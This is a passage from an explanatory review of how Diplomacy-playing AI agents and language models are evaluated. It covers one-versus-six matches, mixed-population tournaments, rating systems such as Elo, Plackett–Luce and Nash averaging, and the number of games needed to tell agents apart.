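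A difference in strength alone cannot explain the results between DORA and SearchBot. The stronger agent should score above 14.3% when it plays six copies of the weaker one, but neither does, and SearchBot scores only 1.1% against six DORAs. The pattern is even stronger between DORA and the human-started agent, with scores of 3.2% in one direction and 2.2% in the other.

These agents learned in different ways, so a quirk of their design might still make them a bad match. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained DORA a second time with the same method but a different seed. One DORA from the first run scored 7.5% (±1.0) against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% (±0.7) against six from the first.

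Two agents with the same design and the same kind of training each look weak among six copies of the other, though either would average 14.3% among copies of itself. A researcher who tested only one direction would conclude that the lone agent was poor, whichever agent that was. The first run may be slightly better, since it scored 7.5% to the second's 3.2%, but its way of playing may just happen to work better against unfamiliar agents.

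The training method does not seem to be at fault either. An agent trained by the same method beat leading human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may settle into different equilibria. The scores fit this explanation well, but they come from only two runs and don't show which orders failed to match. Counting the failed supports between agents from different runs would test the explanation more directly.

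Agents that start from human play seem to stay more compatible with each other. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* trained five agents with each of three methods, all starting from a network that imitates people. When one agent played six copies of an agent from another run of the same method, its average score was between 12.7% and 14.4%, depending on the method, which is close to what it would score among copies of itself. The training methods differ from DORA's in other ways, so the human starting point may not be the only reason.

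Starting from human play doesn't keep an agent compatible forever. Bakhtin and colleagues tested their human-started agent against six SearchBots at three points in training:

| Training updates | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

The agent may have been getting better at playing with its own copies while drifting away from the habits of human-like players, so these scores alone can't show that training was making it worse. When Bakhtin and colleagues let the agent update the orders it considered in training games, it scored even lower, at 20.5% against six SearchBots after 100,000 updates.

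This loss matters for an agent that will play against people, whatever its cause. Playing one copy of such an agent against six human-like opponents is a sensible test, since a person who joins an online game is also one player among seven. But six copies of the same human-like agent play more uniformly than six people would, and an agent can learn to rely on that.

### What is a win against DumbBot worth?

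Weak opponents cause a different problem, because agents of very different quality can all beat them easily. DipNet won three-quarters of its games against six DumbBots but scored only 0.8% against six SearchBots. SearchBot in turn scored 0.5% against six of the human-started agents. An agent can therefore beat DumbBot in most games and still score close to zero against programs from a year or two later.

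Weak opponents can also hide an agent's progress. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, the new agents' scores against six DipNets rose quickly in training and then levelled off, but their scores against opponents drawn from a mixture of 15 stronger agents kept rising.

DumbBot's best-known success shows that a win may be weak evidence of the winner's skill. Norman, who describes his program as "still pretty stupid", reports that it once won outright against three people in a four-player variant of the game. The people knew which power DumbBot was playing, and they all seem to have decided to deal with one another first and finish it off later, but by then it was too late to stop it.

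People still test language models against DumbBot. A recent hobby project trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for good results. The model reportedly won 80% of its games against DumbBot after training, up from 72%.

The 72% win rate before training is perhaps the more informative number, because it suggests that the model could already follow the rules, produce usable orders and take territory from a simple opponent. It also leaves little room for training to show an effect. After training, the win rate rose to 80%, so the share of games the model failed to win fell from 28% to 20%. This could be a useful improvement or partly luck. With 100 games before training and 100 after, the 8-point rise would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

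Even a real improvement could have a narrow cause. If the model practised against DumbBot, it may have learned to exploit that program's habits, as BRBot exploited the Blueprint's. It may also have learned to make fewer formatting mistakes, which would be useful but isn't better strategy.

The hobby project's small language model has a higher win rate (80%) than DipNet, a network trained on human games (74.8%), but the two figures may not count wins the same way. DipNet's figure includes only outright wins. It finished with the most centres in another 9.2% of its games, so it won or led in 84.0%. If the hobby project counted a lead at a turn limit as a win, the right comparison is 80% with 84.0%, and DipNet is ahead.

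The line-ups and seats would also have to match. DipNet faced six DumbBots, and Paquette and colleagues did not correct for differences between the powers. A model would face a different task if it always played France, shared the board with fewer DumbBots, or played games that ended earlier.

A match between one trained model and six untrained copies would be a better test of the training, especially if the reverse match were also played. Judging by the 72%, the untrained model is probably a stronger opponent than DumbBot, and a gain against untrained copies would be harder to attribute to DumbBot's particular weaknesses. The simplest way to compare the model with DipNet is to play one copy of the model against six DipNets, and then one DipNet against six copies of the model.

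## How does a tournament in a mixed population rank agents?

A one-versus-six match shows how two agents do in games with each other, which may be a poor guide to how they would do with other agents. In a *population tournament*, the experimenter fills the seats of many games at random from a fixed pool of different agents. An agent's *population score* is its average score over the games it played.

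### Why researchers mix the opponents

No single ranking fits results that are *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors. This happens even between strong programs in a two-player game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses three Go programs: the rival program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a network that judges positions and one with a network that proposes moves. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of games, the move-proposing version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games.

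If a researcher had used the move-proposing version as the only baseline, the position-judging version would have won 70% of its games and Zen none. The researcher would not have guessed that Zen did better than the position-judging version when the two met.

Bakhtin and colleagues say they tested Diplodocus in a mixed pool because of non-transitivity. They cite agents like BRBot, which do well against imitators of human play but less well against other agents, and the separately trained copies of DORA.

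A mixed pool averages over these cycles without removing them. An agent that can beat only one kind of opponent earns those wins only as often as it meets that kind.

### The Diplodocus procedure

The test that Bakhtin and colleagues ran works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed pool of baseline agents. They used eight.
2. Add the agent under test, which makes nine.
3. For each game, draw an agent for each of the seven powers. All nine agents are equally likely each time, and the same agent may take several seats.
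4. Keep the game only if the agent under test has at least one seat.
5. Average that agent's sum-of-squares scores over the games kept.
6. To test another agent, go back to the original eight baselines and start again.

Each test used 1,000 games. Each seat has an 8/9 chance of going to one of the other eight agents, so the chance that all seven seats do is (8/9)⁷, or 43.8%. The agent under test therefore appears in about 56% of line-ups. To get 1,000 games with that agent, the experimenter has to draw about 1,780 line-ups, but can discard those without it before playing them. If the 1,000 games include line-ups without the agent, only about 560 count towards the score. The published description fits either reading.

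The agent has one seat in 68% of the games that count, two seats in 26% and three or more in 6%, so it plays against at least one copy of itself in nearly a third of them. Copies compete for the same points, which pulls a strong agent's average down towards the reference value of 14.3% and a weak agent's average up towards it. The population score therefore slightly understates the differences between agents.

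Testing each agent separately keeps existing scores valid when a new agent is tested. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* had put all the agents under test into a single pool, where a strong newcomer takes points from everyone else and old scores go out of date. But agents tested separately never meet, so their scores don't show how the best two would do in the same game.

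The eight baselines are less varied than the number suggests:

| Type of baseline | Versions in the pool |
|---|---|
| Plays the best reply to human-imitating opponents, looking one turn ahead | 1 |
| SearchBot's kind of equilibrium search, on networks that imitate people | 2 |
| Diplodocus's kind of search, on networks that imitate people | 4 |
| Diplodocus's kind of search, on networks trained through self-play with a strong pull towards human play | 1 |

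On average, about four of an agent's six opponents come from the two middle rows. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to know how well an agent does against a range of human-like agents, and the pool suits that purpose. But the results are much weaker evidence of how an agent would do among players with very different habits.

### What the Diplodocus test found

Ten agents took the test. The standard error of each score is 1 percentage point.

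| Agent | Method | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from a human start, with human-like candidate orders during training | 20% |
| BRBot | Training against players that imitate people | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start | 15% |
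| HedgeBot | Imitation and one-turn search, newer network | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | Human start, then repeated improvement against earlier versions | 9% |
| SearchBot | Imitation and one-turn search, original network | 7% |
| SL | Imitation only | 6% |

The two versions of Diplodocus scored about twice the reference value, well ahead of the rest. They differ by one point, which is too little to show which is better.

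This BRBot is newer than the one Gray and colleagues built but uses the same idea. Its 18% is above average but ten percentage points below Diplodocus-High. Most of the baselines start from imitation and then use search to improve on it, so an agent trained against pure imitators finds fewer of the mistakes it learned to exploit.

HedgeBot and SearchBot use similar methods, but HedgeBot scores twice as much. It has a newer network and a different algorithm for finding an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the top seven agents in the table the same network design and tested the other three with the models their developers had published. Comparisons among the top seven are therefore better evidence about training methods than comparisons between them and the bottom three.

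DNVI-NPU ranks above DNVI, which ranks above DORA, and this matches how closely their training kept them to human play. The ranking may partly reflect the pool, where agents do better if they fit in with human-like players. In a pool of mostly DORAs, the order might well be reversed, because other agents do so badly among them.

### Richelieu

Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu with and without messages. Their no-press pool had seven agents: Richelieu, Cicero, the two versions of DipNet, SearchBot, DORA and an agent from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. They assigned powers at random and say they typically averaged results over 1,000 games.

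They scored these games with rank points and published only ratios between the agents' scores. Richelieu outscored the six other agents, and its score was about 10% higher than Cicero's. A ratio shows which agent is ahead but not how either compares with the average. Richelieu and Cicero could have scored 22 and 20 points out of 99, or 11 and 10, and the ratio would be the same.

For the games with messages, they divided the seven powers between Richelieu and Cicero, with four for one agent and three for the other. Each copy played for itself. The table gives the average result per player:

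| Line-up | Agent | Win | Most SC | Survived | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Richelieu, 3 Cicero | Richelieu | 6.83% | 8.63% | 39.95% | 44.60% |
| | Cicero | 6.03% | 6.90% | 41.87% | 45.20% |
| 3 Richelieu, 4 Cicero | Richelieu | 6.70% | 8.30% | 40.77% | 44.23% |
| | Cicero | 6.10% | 7.03% | 41.90% | 44.98% |

An advantage of an even split over a one-versus-six match is that the result depends less on whether one agent can fit in with the other, because neither is alone among players with different habits. Richelieu is ahead on wins and on leads in draws in both line-ups, which is mildly encouraging.

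But the differences are small, and Guan and colleagues give no standard errors. As a rough check, we can compare the four identical Richelieus in the line-up that had four of them, which won between 6.2% and 7.4% of their games. That 1.2-point range is wider than the 0.8-point gap between the two agents, and one of the Ciceros won more often than the weakest Richelieu. Guan and colleagues instead attribute the narrow gap to the many games that end in draws when three or four similarly strong players are on the board.

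Richelieu's margin was much larger against an agent that its developers built with AutoGPT, a general framework for language-model agents. In games with three Richelieus and four AutoGPT agents, each Richelieu won an average of 9.10% of its games and led in another 18.33%, while each AutoGPT agent won 1.63% and led in another 4.10%. By the developers' definition of defeat, Richelieu lost 34.30% of its games and the AutoGPT agent lost 61.37%.

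Guan and colleagues also tried Richelieu without some of its parts, using three copies against four Ciceros:

| Version of Richelieu | Win | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Also judges the other players' intentions | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Also sets intermediate goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Also follows a set procedure for negotiating | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Also consults its memory of earlier play | 5.2% | 48.7% |
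| Also learns from games against itself | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The largest gain came with the intermediate goals. The parts were added in a fixed order, so the gain from each one may depend on which parts were already there.

The choice of language model also mattered. After self-play, only the GPT-4 version of Richelieu won more often than Cicero, by a narrow margin of about 0.7 percentage points. The Llama 3 version won about as often as Cicero, and the versions using two Chinese models, Spark Desk and ERNIE Bot, won 0.7 and 1.6 points less often.

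### DipLLM

Xu and colleagues also describe their main test of DipLLM as a population test, but each game was a one-versus-six match between two kinds of agent drawn from a pool of five. Averaging over several opponents makes the result depend less on any one pairing. With only two kinds of agent in each game, though, the test doesn't show how DipLLM copes with neighbours who play differently from one another.

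| Agent | Sum of squares | Win | Most SC | Survived | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% (±0.1) | 22.3% (±0.2) | 29.3% (±0.2) | 50.3% (±0.7) | 27.4% (±0.1) |
| Cicero | 20.8% (±0.3) | 20.5% (±0.2) | 28.7% (±0.2) | 50.1% (±0.5) | 29.4% (±0.2) |
| DNVI | 6.6% (±0.1) | 4.3% (±0.1) | 5.0% (±0.1) | 35.8% (±0.3) | 59.9% (±0.7) |
| DORA | 5.7% (±0.1) | 4.7% (±0.1) | 3.9% (±0.2) | 33.0% (±0.6) | 62.3% (±0.8) |
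| DipNet | 1.8% (±0.1) | 1.1% (±0.1) | 1.1% (±0.1) | 30.1% (±0.4) | 68.8% (±0.7) |

Xu and colleagues do not say how many games they played, and the number can't be worked out from the errors. If the errors come from counting individual games, ±0.7 on DipLLM's survival rate implies about 5,000 games, while ±0.1 on its defeat rate implies well over 50,000. Xu and colleagues may instead have calculated the errors from a few batches of games. Either way, it's hard to know how reliable the 2.2-point lead over Cicero is.

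All five agents played without search to save computing time. This weakens Cicero, DNVI and DORA, which were designed to use search. The table therefore compares the agents' networks rather than the complete agents.

To address this, Xu and colleagues gave Cicero its search back and played one DipLLM, still without search, against six Ciceros. They varied how long the Ciceros searched and report that DipLLM stayed above 14.3% each time. In a further experiment, they gave DipLLM a small amount of search:

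| DipLLM's search steps | Sum of squares | Win | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% | 37.0% |

Xu and colleagues name DipNet as the opponent here in their text, but Cicero in the table caption. Cicero seems more likely, because DipLLM without search scored 29.4% against six DipNets elsewhere in the paper. If the opponent was Cicero, DipLLM's score was above the reference value of 14.3% even without search, but its win rate was not. Xu and colleagues write that the win rate stayed above 14.3%, but they probably mean the score.

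The DipLLM paper does not report the reverse test, in which one Cicero agent with search plays against six DipLLMs, so DipLLM's result might mean that a lone agent of a different type generally does well against six Ciceros.

The comparison with DipNet also shows that DipLLM's strength depends on both its Diplomacy training and its method of choosing orders one unit at a time. The underlying language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 9.9% against six DipNets when it used this method without the training, and 29.4% with the training. A trained version that chose all its orders at once scored only 0.8%.

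DipLLM also scored much higher in a pool with three general-purpose language models, averaging 60.7% instead of 23.0%. Xu and colleagues left two weak language-model agents out of the main pool to keep the opposition competitive. Including them would probably have raised the scores of the other five.

In the pool of language models, DipLLM's win rate was 69.7%, higher than its average score, which is impossible if each win earns a full point. This supports the suspicion that Xu and colleagues applied the sum-of-squares formula to won games too. DipLLM also had the "most SC" in 68.2% of games. By definition, no game should count as both a win and "most SC", but the two rates add up to 137.9%, so the "most SC" column is unreliable, perhaps in the main table too.

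### From games to ratings

The simplest ranking orders agents by their population scores. This works if all of them faced the same opponents equally often. It is unreliable when the pool changes, as in a league that new language models keep joining. A model that joined late may have a lower average only because its opponents were better.

Rating systems try to correct for this by estimating a strength for each player from its results and the strength of its opponents. The best known is Elo, which chess federations use. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

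10^(R_A/400) ÷ (10^(R_A/400) + 10^(R_B/400)).

A player rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. After a game, each player's rating changes by a constant, such as 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. The favourite in this example gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, is a similar rating system. It stores an estimated skill and an uncertainty for each player, so a newcomer's rating changes quickly at first and settles as they play more games. It can also use the finishing order of a game with many players.

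The basic Elo formula covers only two players. Splitting a Diplomacy game into its 21 pairs of players and treating each pair as a match gives results that are not independent, since one player's collapse can improve several neighbours' results at once. For their tournament against people, Bakhtin and colleagues used a multiplayer version of Elo that also corrects for the power each player controlled. It starts by assuming that most ratings lie within about 350 points of zero, which prevents extreme ratings for people who played only a few games.

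The *Plackett–Luce model* handles any number of players directly. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), it generalises the Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo rests. Each player has a positive number for its skill, written λ (lambda), and the chance that player *i* wins a seven-player game is its share of the total:

P(*i* wins) = λ_i ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇).

Suppose player A has a skill of 4, B has 2, and the other five have 1 each. The total is 11, so A wins 36.4% of games, B wins 18.2% and each of the others 9.1%. To predict a full finishing order, the model removes the winner and repeats the draw among those who remain. If A comes first, the remaining total is 7, so B has a 2/7 chance of coming second. The chance that A finishes first, B second and a particular one of the others third is 4/11 × 2/7 × 1/5, or about 2%.

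In this model, A is twice as likely to win as B, whoever else is playing. This is a strong assumption for Diplomacy, where B might do better than A among players who share B's habits. Draws are also a difficulty, because the experimenter has to either turn them into a finishing order, for example by counting supply centres, or leave them out.

### Agent Island, a worked example

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) applied the Plackett–Luce model to a seven-player game of persuasion for language models. The game has no board, but like full-press Diplomacy it depends on private deals and has at most one winner.

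In each of five rounds, every remaining player chooses another for a private conversation. They all then make a speech to the group and vote to eliminate one player. After the fifth round two players are left, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. A player who reaches the final by betraying others may therefore have to ask them for their votes.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. The program drew seven different models for each game and gave them anonymous names. Raw win rates would be hard to compare because Murphy dropped some models along the way for poor results, unreliable service or high cost, so the strength of a model's opposition depended on when it played.

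Murphy estimated the skills with a *Bayesian* version of the model, which begins with a guess about each skill and revises it as results come in. The initial guess is an average skill of 1. The program then repeats two steps 2,000 times and discards the first 500 rounds, while the estimates are still settling. In the first step, it draws a random number for each game, which averages 1 divided by the total skill of the seven players. In the second, it draws a new skill for each model from a distribution whose average is

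(1 + the model's wins) ÷ (1 + the sum of the random numbers for its games).

Games against strong opponents add less to the denominator, so the same number of wins against them gives a higher skill. Suppose a model wins 10 of its 50 games. If the total skill in each game is 10, the random numbers add up to about 5 and the model's skill is about 11/6, or 1.8. If the total skill is 7, they add up to about 7.1 and the model's skill is about 1.4.

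Here are some of the results:

| Rank | Model | Games | Wins | Win rate | Estimated skill | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 152 | 68 | 44.7% | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 249 | 77 | 30.9% | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 246 | 69 | 28.0% | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 268 | 58 | 21.6% | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 2 | 40.0% | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 |
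| 11 | o3 | 46 | 12 | 26.1% | 1.50 | 0.71–2.69 |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 |

GPT-5.2 Pro has the second-highest win rate in the table but ranks seventh, because two wins in five games move its rating only slightly from the initial guess. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game and still ranks above 29 other models. Its rank reflects the initial guess much more than its play, as its very wide range shows.

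The model o3 won more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but has a lower estimated skill. Working backwards through the formula gives an average total skill of about 6 in o3's games and nearly 10 in those of Opus 4.7. If its assumptions hold, the rating system has therefore corrected for o3's weaker opposition.

The estimates also give the probability that one model is better than another. The probability that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%. The probability that GPT-5.2, in second place, is better than GPT-5.3-Codex, in third, is only about 66%, so their order could easily be wrong. Murphy notes that skills take longer to estimate when only the winner is recorded, and that the statistical model could also use more detailed results.

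The final votes cast doubt on the main assumption. When the finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic effect could be due to chance. The players' names were hidden, so voters were presumably responding to how the finalists wrote or played.

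This matters for the ranking because 11 of the 49 models, including the top four, came from OpenAI. In a pool with fewer OpenAI models, the leaders might receive fewer votes and lower ratings even if they played the same way. Murphy accepts that the preference calls the scoring model into question, since the scoring model does not account for such effects.

### How copies can reverse a ranking

A pool can favour an agent simply because it contains several versions of the same opponent. Suppose a researcher compares agents A and B against two kinds of opponent, X and Y, with these average scores:

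| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 10% |
| Agent B | 14% | 22% |

If an agent's population score is the average over all the opponents in the pool, the ranking depends on how many versions of each the researcher includes:

| Pool | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X, one Y | 20% | 18% | A |
| One X, three near-copies of Y | 15% | 20% | B |
| Three near-copies of X, one Y | 25% | 16% | A |

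Neither A nor B has changed. The researcher may not have meant to favour B. A laboratory that trains three versions of Y may add them all to the pool just because they are available.

The effect could be stronger in a real game of Diplomacy than in this simple average, because near-copies playing together may also cooperate better than unrelated agents would.

Elo has the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent's rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices should have equal ratings, but if the pool has a second "rock", "paper" wins two of its three matches and gets the highest rating.

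Even without copies, Elo cannot represent a cycle. For the three Go programs, it wrongly predicted that the move-proposing version would beat the position-judging version and that the position-judging version would beat Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues propose an extended Elo that gives each player extra numbers describing whom it tends to beat. This version picked the right favourite in all three pairings, but its ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

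### Nash averaging and its limits

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which replaces the plain average with one whose weights come from an imaginary game played on the table of results.

In the example with A and B, one imaginary player picks an agent to get a high score, and the other picks an opponent to keep that score low. If the second player always picked Y, the first would respond with B and get 22%. The second player's best plan is to pick X three-sevenths of the time (43%) and Y four-sevenths (57%). Both agents then average 18.6%, so the first player gains nothing by preferring one to the other. The two players' best plans together form a *Nash equilibrium*.

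The equilibrium proportions become the weights. If the researcher adds two copies of Y, the three Ys share the same 57%, and both agents still score 18.6%. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. A researcher can then include every available agent without duplicates distorting the result.

The example also shows a drawback of Nash averaging. A and B tie because each is better against one kind of opponent. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs. A tie may describe the evidence fairly, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to pick a winner.

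Nash averaging can also ignore most of the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when results for many more are available. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which trained teams for simulated football, used Nash averaging to choose opponents from ten existing teams. Only three received any weight, although their results were non-transitive, so they still made a varied test.

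A more basic problem is that Nash averaging needs a game between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Diplomacy has seven players. One-versus-six results can fill the table if the six copies are treated as one opponent, but this gives up the mixed line-ups that were the reason for a population tournament. A full table of mixed line-ups would need 6,435 entries for nine agents in seven seats, or nearly 4.8 million if it matters who plays which power. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to games with more players do not guarantee that ratings stay the same when copies of an agent are added, and proposes a rating method that does.

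Sometimes a researcher may want copies to count, because the people an agent will play with may mostly have similar habits, and including several human-like baselines is a crude way to give those habits more weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that a method unaffected by copies of a task offers no way to mark one task as more important than another. For the Diplodocus pool, a researcher could report the scores twice, once with the four versions of the same search agent counted separately and once with them counted as one. If the order stays the same, the ranking does not depend on how many versions of that agent were in the pool.

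## How many games does it take to tell two agents apart?

Even in a well-chosen pool, one agent may outscore another by luck. The number of games needed to rule that out depends mainly on how much results vary from game to game and how far apart the agents really are.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | What an experimenter can do about it |
|---|---|
| The power an agent plays | Give every agent each power equally often |
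| The other six players | Use the same opponents for every agent, or draw them from the same pool |
| Random choices of orders and messages | Play more games |
| Changes to an agent during the test | Record versions and alternate the agents' games |
| Differences between training runs | Train the agent several times |

When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company may replace the model behind a name during a test, and the change is easy to overlook. Duffy and colleagues list both the May and the June 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro among their models. If one agent plays all its games in May and another plays in June, an update can look like a difference between the agents. Alternating their games spreads the effect of an update over both.

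Researchers also change their own agents while testing them. SearchBot's 116 games against people took three months. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the model during that time because pausing their research for so long would have been impractical. Their average therefore combines results from a series of versions.

Something similar happened in Chan's (2026) 61 games of a seven-player Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, reported in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In some games, one player consulted the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, before giving orders. Because of a settings change partway through, this player received only a number and a line diagram in the first six of these games, but the full text in the last four.

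A thousand games measure one trained network accurately, but a second run of the same training may produce a network that plays differently, as happened with DORA's two runs. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs, however many games each network plays. Gray and colleagues reported the average of six runs when they trained agents to exploit a fixed opponent.

### What a seed can fix

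Experimenters who run every agent on their own computers can replay a game exactly by fixing the seeds and the software versions, but that game is still only one of a wide range the agents could have played. SearchBot's orders, for example, depend heavily on the seed because its search relies on random sampling. Gray and colleagues ran the search for the opening turn with 1,024 different seeds. By their measure, opponents who knew the seed could exploit the resulting strategy about 23 times as much as opponents who did not.

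With hosted models, a seed may not even make a game repeatable. Some providers offer no seed setting. A provider's servers may also do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order from one request to the next, which can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In the harness that Duffy and colleagues built, a reply that misses the time limit can also result in a default order, whatever the seed.

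Reusing a random seed gives two agents the same luck only until their orders differ. For example, agents A and B might each play France with seed 1 against the same opponents. Once A and B give different orders, the opponents face different boards and have different legal orders, so the same random number selects a different move. If an opponent also uses one more random number in one game than in the other, all its later draws shift.

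Two games can diverge quickly even when each player is unlikely to change its orders. If each of the seven players has a 5% chance per turn of giving different orders in the second game, the probability that the two games are still identical is 0.95³⁵, or 17%, after five turns and 3% after ten.

Matching games in this way saves effort only if their results stay correlated. If scores have the same variance σ² for both agents and a correlation of ρ between matched games, the difference between their averages over *n* pairs has variance

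2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n.

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of games required. The correlation from the shared seed falls towards zero as the games diverge, though playing the same power against the same opponents may preserve some correlation.

### From variation to a number of games

The standard error of a win rate follows from a short calculation. Count a win as 1 and any other result as 0. If the agent's true win rate is *p*, its result is 1 − *p* away from the average in a share *p* of games, and *p* away in the rest. The average squared distance, or variance, is

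p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging *n* independent games divides the variance by *n*, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If an agent's true win rate is one in seven, the standard error of its measured win rate is about 35 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of games.

| Games | Standard error | Where about 95% of measured win rates fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.8 points | 0–30% |
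| 100 | 3.5 points | 7–21% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 12–16% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

The formula is unreliable for very short tests. If an agent wins none of its 20 games, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent's true win rate were certain to be zero. Yet an agent with a true win rate of one in seven has a 4.6% chance of that result. The *Wilson interval*, which Duffy and colleagues use for the success rates of persuasion attempts, avoids this problem. For no wins in 20 games, its 95% range runs from 0% to 16%, which includes an average player's win rate of one in seven (about 14%).

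To plan a comparison, a researcher has to decide which errors to tolerate. By a common convention, a test should report a difference between equally good agents at most 5% of the time (the 5% level) and should detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of games for each agent is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

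At the 5% level, a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. For the measured difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it.

For true win rates of 14.3% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.282 ÷ 0.00327, or about 680 games per agent. The number falls quickly for larger differences:

| Agent A's true win rate | Agent B's true win rate | Games per agent |
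|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 17% | 2,800 |
| 14.3% | 20% | 680 |
| 14.3% | 25% | 210 |
| 14.3% | 30% | 106 |
| 14.3% | 40% | 43 |

With 20 games each, agent B would have to win about half its games for the test to be reliable. Duffy and colleagues paid $15 to $250 for 20 games, depending on the model. At those prices, 680 games would cost about $500 to $8,500 per model.

Comparing an agent with a fixed reference value takes fewer games than comparing two agents, because only the agent's own rate is uncertain. About 320 games are enough to distinguish a true rate of 20% from a known 14.3%.

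Scores that give credit for draws also tend to vary less than wins. For a score between 0 and 1 with average *p*, the variance can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*), and it reaches that limit only if every game scores 0 or 1. SearchBot averaged 26.6% against people with a standard error of 3.2 points over 116 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 34 points per game. It would have been 44 points if every game had scored 0 or 1. Partial credit therefore reduced the number of games needed for a given precision by about 40%.

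### Seven results from one game

The seven scores from one game are not independent pieces of evidence. If they always sum to one, a higher score for one player means a lower combined score for the other six. If all seven players' scores are also equally variable, the correlation between any two averages −1/6.

In a one-versus-six match, the lone agent's average score completely determines its opponents' average, so the opponents' 600 scores from 100 games add no information to the lone agent's 100. A researcher who treats all 700 scores as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two agents. If scores vary equally in every seat, the true standard error is about 8% larger than the researcher's estimate.

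Labels such as "defeated" can cause a bigger error. Suppose the lone agent wins outright in half of its 100 games, a rule records all six opponents as defeated in those games, and everyone survives the rest. The opponents' defeat rate is 50%. Treating the 600 results as independent gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. But all six opponents share the same result in every game, so the correct standard error is 5 points, and the researcher would need six times as many games to reduce it to 2.

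The remedy is to treat each game as one observation. The evaluator calculates one number per game, such as the average score of an agent's copies, and then calculates the standard error from those numbers. For more complicated measures, the *bootstrap* can estimate the standard error. From 100 games, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates the standard error. The program must draw whole games, each with all seven results.

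Even whole games may not be independent if agents remember earlier ones. Chan had Claude Opus 4.6 play all seven states and changed the instructions of only one, Han. The main comparison covered 41 games in four groups, and different states tended to win in each:

| What Han received | Games | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| A general prompt to reflect | 11 | Yan won 7 |
| I Ching readings | 10 | Qin won none |
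| Tarot readings | 10 | Qin won 5 |
| I Ching readings with the English commentary scrambled | 10 | Qi won 5 |

Chan shuffled the group labels among the 41 games 100,000 times and found differences this large in only about 0.1% of the shuffles. This test treats each game as a separate observation, which is normally correct. But after each game, all seven players wrote down lessons and used them in later games of the same group. An early win for Qin could have changed how everyone played in the next nine games.

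Each group was therefore one continuous history, as Chan acknowledges. A second series with tarot readings might have produced a different favourite. To separate the effect of the readings from chance events in a single history, an experimenter would have to run several series for each group and count each series as one observation.

### Balancing the powers

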